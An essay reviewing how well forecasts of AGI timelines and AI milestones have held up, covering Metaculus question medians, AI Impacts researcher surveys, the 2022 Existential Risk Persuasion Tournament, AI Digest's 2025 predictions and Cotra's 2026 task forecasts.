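The Metaculus crowd gave dates without a shared model. In Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), open since that January, a single system has to meet four conditions:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind used for the silver award of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots.
- It scores at least 90% on a hard test of pronouns such as WinoGrande.
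- It does well on the mathematics section of the SAT from pictures of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data.
- It learns the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

It must also be able to explain what it is doing.

| Date of forecast | Median | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 |
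| October 2021 | 2047 | 25 |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | 20 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | 3 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 |
| Early 2026 | June 2028 | 2 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | 1 |

The first drop fits the timing of GPT-3's release, but only about twenty people had made forecasts by early 2020. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from The Decoder's article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which reported 747 forecasters soon after GPT-4's release.

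The crowd's shift around 2021 is strange, because its median date for AGI moved 15 years later in 14 months. Some delay was reasonable, since no system had qualified as AGI in that time. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, a median 12 years away means about 5.6% a year, and 14 months without AGI should move the median 14 months later. A median 25 years away means about 2.7% a year. Fourteen months without AGI are only 1.04 times as likely at the second rate as at the first, so the absence of AGI alone gave almost no reason to switch to the lower rate.

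The drift in the crowd's median more likely came from a change in who was forecasting, though no record of individual forecasters' reasons exists to confirm this. When a group grows from a few dozen people to several hundred, its median can move a long way without anyone changing their mind. The newcomers could also read Cotra's report, which had a median of 2050, and surveys in which researchers had given similar dates. One user suggested that forecasters were disappointed GPT-4 hadn't appeared, but the crowd on the same site expected it in August 2022, so its absence in 2021 should not have been a surprise. Research news doesn't explain the drift either, since one reader recalled 2021 as a year full of results that favoured scaling.

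People have also disagreed about why the drift ended. The turn seems to have come around December 2021, when word of chain of thought was just beginning to spread and before Chinchilla, PaLM and the other well-known results of the following spring. The data are too noisy to fix the month, though. As a joke, one reader fitted a line to the forecasts from 2022 onwards and found that the date was getting closer by 16 years each year, which put the arrival of AGI on Halloween 2023. The result shows the danger of extending a trend in opinion as if it were a trend in technology.

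The forecast has changed little since then. January 2026, an earlier median, passed with the question unresolved, but a median leaves half the probability for later dates. Metaculus later showed half the probability between late September 2026 and November 2029. The median is now 20 months later than it was in spring 2023, after more than three years of very fast progress.

The conditions are part of the reason. Current models clearly have the mathematical ability, but developers train them on much of the web, which includes many SAT papers, so the limit of ten papers is nearly impossible to meet or check. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, and somebody also has to put one system through all four tests. The crowd is therefore partly forecasting whether anyone will do that and how strictly the site's administrators will interpret rules from 2020.

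### The harder question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* opened in August 2020 and has stricter criteria. A system must pass two hours of questioning, with text, images and sound, by people trying to expose it as a machine. It must also have expert knowledge in many fields and be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

The median followed a similar path, from mid-2057 in the spring of 2022 to October 2031 a year later. By October 2025 it had moved later, to June 2033, according to Metaculus, and a copy kept by Longterm Wiki shows April 2033 for February 2026. Later in 2026 it fell to November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. That range is more than twice as wide as the one for weakly general AI. The model car requirement probably accounts for much of the difference, because it tests physical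 skill as well as reasoning, and robots have advanced more slowly than language models.

### Dates that have run out

Predictions that were too early are easier to identify, because their deadlines have passed. In July 2020 Elon Musk told the *New York Times* that AI "vastly smarter than humans" was less than five years away. AI systems earned gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025, but that October the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, fewer than a system vastly smarter than people would have completed. Musk also said that things would get unstable or weird, but that prediction is too vague to score.

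In *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023*, a less famous forecaster reviews their own bolder prediction, a 2020 Facebook post that put AGI one to three years away. The post argued that GPT-3 was nearing human performance at language, and that surpassing people at predicting the next word might be enough for general intelligence, because that task also covers reasoning and research. The forecaster also took seriously Branwen's point that a prompt can prove that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Since any failure might then be due to the prompt, GPT-3 could look much closer to AGI than it was.

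In 2023 the forecaster admitted to three mistakes: they had greatly underestimated the compute needed, counted on better network designs that hadn't come, and underestimated how hard robotics was. They still believed that predicting the next word would be enough for human-level AI, and that only their timing had been wrong. For a new estimate, they applied a joke that software engineers' time estimates should be multiplied by six, and got 2026 to 2038. That period has now begun, and the estimate can't be proved wrong until it ends.

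Both forecasts were too early, whichever definition is used. Even OpenAI, which has the most favourable view of its own models, dates the probable beginning of AGI to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, more than a year after Musk's deadline and almost three years after the other forecast's.

In August 2020, a LessWrong thread invited users to draw their whole probability curve for the arrival of AGI, which is a much better format. So far, only the part of each curve before December 2026 can be scored. If AGI hasn't arrived, someone who put 10% there beats someone who put 40%, but the order reverses for anyone who accepts OpenAI's view that it has. A thread that let each reader define "AGI" would still have no agreed winner.

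### Refuted, or only out of favour

| Forecast | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within one to three years of 2020 | By the end of 2023 | Refuted |
| Musk, July 2020 | By July 2025 | Refuted |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI, spring 2023 | Median January 2026 | Passed; a 50% forecast that didn't come true |
| Kokotajlo, with Cotra's model | Median about 2030 | Open |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI, August 2020 | Median 2032 | Open |
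| Metaculus, weakly general AI, October 2021 | Median 2047 | Open, out of favour |
| Cotra, 2020 | Median about 2050 | Open, out of favour |

Cotra's forecast has done very well so far. Transformative AI, which Karnofsky defines in *Forecasting transformative AI* as AI that brings about "a new, qualitatively different future", hasn't arrived, and Cotra put little of her 15% into the first few years. If she gave 3% to the period up to now, her Brier score so far is 0.0009, far better than that of anyone who expected transformative AI by 2025. But nothing known today rules out its arrival in 2030. She gave that less than 10%, so if it happens, her score on that question will be above 0.81.

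One of the inputs to Cotra's forecast was wrong by a measured amount, which is good reason to doubt her date of 2050. Most forecasters now give an earlier year, but that is much weaker evidence because their opinion has shifted so much. People often compare her forecast with the Metaculus crowd's, although the Metaculus question is about something easier to achieve than transformative AI. In October 2021 her median was three years from the crowd's, so judged by that standard her forecast would have looked good. Eighteen months later the gap was 24 years, though her report had not changed.

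Current forecasts also build on the same earlier work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes how Davidson and Epoch AI adopted Cotra's method of estimating the compute requirement and added the effect of AI on research. The group's own model also converts progress into effective compute, and in a 2026 update the group reported that its dates had become slightly earlier. Agreement between models built on the same measurements is only weak evidence that they are right. If growth in compute slows at the end of the decade, their dates will probably all be too early.

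Older forecasts show that opinion of a prediction can change long before its date arrives. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would come in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. That seemed eccentric for most of the time since, but it is now close to the middle of published opinion, although the date hasn't come yet.

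## Whether surveyed researchers and later forecasters made the same errors

Forecasters in 2020 and 2021 based their predictions on one startling model. If that was why so many of them underestimated language models, people asked before GPT-3 or well after it should have done better. Machine-learning researchers answered similar questions in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, and several sets of predictions for 2025 and 2026 have now been scored.

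### Four surveys and a gap

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led three of the surveys, and a separate team ran the one in 2019.

| Survey | Answers | Even chance of human-level AI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| Autumn 2019 | 296 usable | 2060 | 41 |
| Summer 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 38 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

None of the surveys covers the year and a half after GPT-3's release. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Baobao Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) collected most of its answers in September and October 2019. A technical error had dropped some questions, so people completed a corrected version between 10 and 14 March 2020, two months before GPT-3's release.

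Researchers' reaction to GPT-3 has to be inferred from the surveys before and after its release, which gave the same date for human-level AI. Over that period, the Metaculus crowd's date moved by more than a decade in each direction. Between the last two surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out and the researchers' date moved 13 years earlier.

The 2019 figure is not quite comparable with Grace's because the 2019 team set a lower bar. It asked about machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while Grace asked about unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2019 team also asked Grace's question again to 49 people who had answered it in 2016, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, that change could be chance.

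*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed everyone who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 21% replied. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to authors from six conferences and journals and offered each $50, but only 15% took part. People in industry and heavily cited authors were less likely to answer, though citation counts made no significant difference to the dates people predicted.

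### How much the wording matters

Grace's team asked half the respondents by what year a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was to arrive within a given number of years. Both questions should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 the first group put human-level AI 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away.

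Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked when machines could do every task gave 2047, while those asked about every occupation gave 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of about 70 years is hard to justify. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain it. One possibility is that the people asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder.

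We can therefore learn little from a single date in these surveys, but more from the change between them, because Grace's team kept the wording and mix of questions nearly constant. Even the wording that produces later dates gave an estimate of 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both wordings combined in 2022.

### Essays, Python and the Putnam

Most of the surveys' milestones are narrower than human-level AI, and many can now be checked. The table gives median dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys, as Alexander lists them in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

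| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay that gets a good grade | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
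| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Beat the best people at the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander's grades stop in 2023, so the dates for the two mathematics tasks come from later events. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. In October 2026 OpenAI posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had mostly worked from a single prompt.

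In early 2023, the forecasts from the 2016 survey looked remarkably good. Alexander counted six milestones that the researchers had expected too early and six too late. Levermore (2023) judged that the researchers had expected about nine of 32 milestones by then and that ten had happened, and gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if all the dates had been 1.5 times further away or closer.

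But someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that happened, would have scored 0.215. The researchers were right about the overall pace but didn't know much about which tasks would come first. Levermore's method is a little unfair to them, since it rounds their probabilities down to the nearest one they had stated. The grading is also subjective. Levermore marked the history essay as not achieved even though ChatGPT had been out for three months.

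Levermore found that writing and programming had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly, errors that cancelled out in the total. The researchers had therefore underestimated language models, as people who had just seen GPT-3 would do four years later. When the researchers were surveyed, hardly anyone was paying attention to such models.

### Predicting things that had already happened

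In the summer of 2022 Grace's team repeated the questions, including some about tasks that machines could already do. A program had beaten champions at poker in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. The median forecast for both writing the Python programs and grouping objects was 2025, though machines had done both in 2021. The survey's wording makes these errors worse, because it asked only when a well-funded laboratory could do the task within a year if it chose to.

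Respondents might reasonably have assumed that nobody would ask about a task already done, and so read the question as asking for something harder. Alexander checked this explanation against five more milestones that judges decided ChatGPT had achieved. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, so respondents had no such reason to misread those questions, but their median answers still put the milestones four to ten years away.

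Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current year is. If they did only that, every predicted date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas dates they had fixed in mind would not have moved at all. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two. The habit did no harm in 2016, when moderately hard tasks were five to ten years away, but by 2022 many were only months away.

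Alexander judged the 2022 answers much worse than those of 2016, which was fair in 2023. The 2022 respondents' record has since improved because of their forecasts about mathematics. They were two years too late on the Putnam, compared with 26 for the 2016 respondents, and 11 years too late on publishable theorems, compared with 40. They had learned something from the six years in between, but their forecasts were better only for tasks that were still some way off.

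The 2023 survey came after GPT-4, and its respondents still misjudged the order in which AI would master tasks. They expected a machine to wire a new house in 17 years, prove publishable theorems in 22, and solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27. A proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, came with AI's help in November 2026, three years after the survey. Altman had made the same mistake in 2021 when he ranked tasks by how hard people find them.

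### The tournament of 2022

The researchers in these surveys knew AI but had no particular skill at forecasting, and in 2023 they spent a median of about 16 minutes on the whole questionnaire. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether skill and effort help. Between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, argued with one another and revised their numbers. Some were experts in those fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many kinds of questions.

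By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
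| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These forecasters were working in the months when Minerva's jump on MATH was news, so one large surprise wasn't enough to correct them. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38. Giving low probabilities to dramatic change is usually a good habit, and it probably made the superforecasters more accurate on nuclear weapons but less accurate on AI.

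The typical participant in either group also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than an individual's forecast, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

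The tournament's participants overestimated progress in some areas, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024 was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Like Kokotajlo in his forecast about chip factories, they were too optimistic about things that have to be built.

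Their forecast of spending on AI was further off than any of the benchmark forecasts. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost between about $100 million and $180 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training during the tournament, had already cost over $100 million. A 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence called the forecast a massive underestimate. A reader of the post found that the experts had started with a much higher figure, but discussion with the superforecasters had persuaded them to lower it, which made their forecast less accurate.

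The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use forecasters' short-term accuracy to judge whose views of long-term danger to trust. It found no correlation between accuracy and those views, so the results favour neither the optimists nor the pessimists about catastrophe.

### Forecasts for 2025

In late 2024 AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents differed greatly from the surveyed researchers. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, defining it much as Grace did, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

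| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined yearly sales rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
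| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Some respondents guessed too low for Cybench because they thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores for hacking. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced a score of about 24% for its o3 model while the survey was open, and later respondents started from that score.

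Revenue was the clearest failure, but only about half of it was a failure of foresight. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Respondents saw a starting figure from August 2024, and by that December the true rate was about $6.4 billion, or 1.4 times that figure. The remaining factor of 1.4 came from underestimating growth. Many respondents had assumed that sales would double or triple in a year, but sales rose 4.8-fold. Respondents underestimated how much customers would pay for AI even though they expected it to transform the world within a few years.

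Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters, erred in a different direction on benchmarks. According to Planned Obsolescence, her forecasts were too high on almost all of them except FrontierMath. On revenue she made the common error of guessing too low, predicting $17 billion. This is the reverse of the conventional view that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical use, a mistake she felt she had made in earlier years.

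Kokotajlo's second scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was also too fast. In early 2026, its writers graded the first year by estimating, for each measurable prediction, how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. The average across categories was about 65%, so a change that took 12 months in the scenario would have taken about 18 in reality. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the writers considered less informative than model capabilities.

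Most of the story's descriptions held up better than its numbers. It correctly predicted agents that would impress in demonstrations, bungle ordinary tasks and still be used in many companies. It gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the actual lead was two months at most. In the story, AI progresses from automated programming to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, that progression would last from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. The writers also expected growth in computing power to slow, which would push that back by up to another year.

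In 2021 Kokotajlo greatly underestimated the gain from better algorithms, whereas in 2025 he overestimated how much progress a year would bring. The two forecasts cover different lengths of time, though, and a small error in pace is easier to detect over one year than over five.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra named two tasks in each of five fields, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about 20%. She checked them on 13 August, and Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives the results.

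| Field | 80% task | By August | 20% task | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Rival a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*, a new card game | No |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not quite | Make a longer film fit for a festival | No |
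| Making games | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably | Make an excellent ten-hour one | No |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Yes | Write a paper fit for a top journal | In spirit |

Her probabilities implied that about five of the ten would happen by 31 December. On a generous count, four had happened by August, with 61% of the time gone. That fits her estimate that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. The paper is the doubtful case, because although models had settled more than a dozen open questions by then, several people told her that the models couldn't yet explain the work well enough to write it up by themselves.

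She was also too cautious about the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the record was just under five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she considered that prediction clearly too low. Before she published, people whose judgement she respected had told her that her forecasts were somewhat too bold.

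Cotra graded her own predictions with a lot of help from two AI models, which sometimes disagreed with each other. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI, so the results may exaggerate how fast AI is becoming useful. The wedding is the least clearly defined task on the list, and in August AI was nowhere near able to do it.

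Her revenue forecast can't be scored until the year ends. She predicted that the same three companies would have a combined yearly revenue rate of $110 billion in December 2026, with a 60% chance that it would be between $60 billion and $300 billion. Fortune reported that OpenAI's rate alone was about $50 billion at the end of November.

### A smaller error, or different people

Forecasts made about a year ahead give the fairest comparison. In 2021 the Hypermind crowd expected the best scores on MATH and MMLU to rise by a total of 19 percentage points, which was 28% of the actual 67-point rise. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts for the four percentage-scored benchmarks implied a total rise of 134 points, which was 84% of the actual 160-point rise, or 78% if measured from o3's scores. These forecasts still missed by an average of ten points per test, but forecasters no longer expected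 progress to nearly stop.

Some of this improvement probably came from learning. By late 2024 forecasters had several years of results to extrapolate from, and Steinhardt's forecasts had improved in the same way after a single bad year. But the AI Digest respondents were also self-selected enthusiasts, and a similar group might have done better in 2021 too. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

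Specialists chosen more systematically remain very divided. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly questioned a panel of AI experts. According to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one question was how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave 81% for 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the question 14 years before that deadline, so the 81% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.04 and the 30% forecast earns 0.49.

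Forecasters' largest errors are now about money and advanced mathematics, where they have kept guessing too low. They have overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, and *AI 2027* predicted faster overall progress than has occurred. The quality of the available data partly explains why forecasts were more accurate on some subjects than others. Benchmark records are public and up to date, but companies' sales figures come out late and in inconsistent forms, and until 2026 forecasters had no trend in solved open problems to extend.
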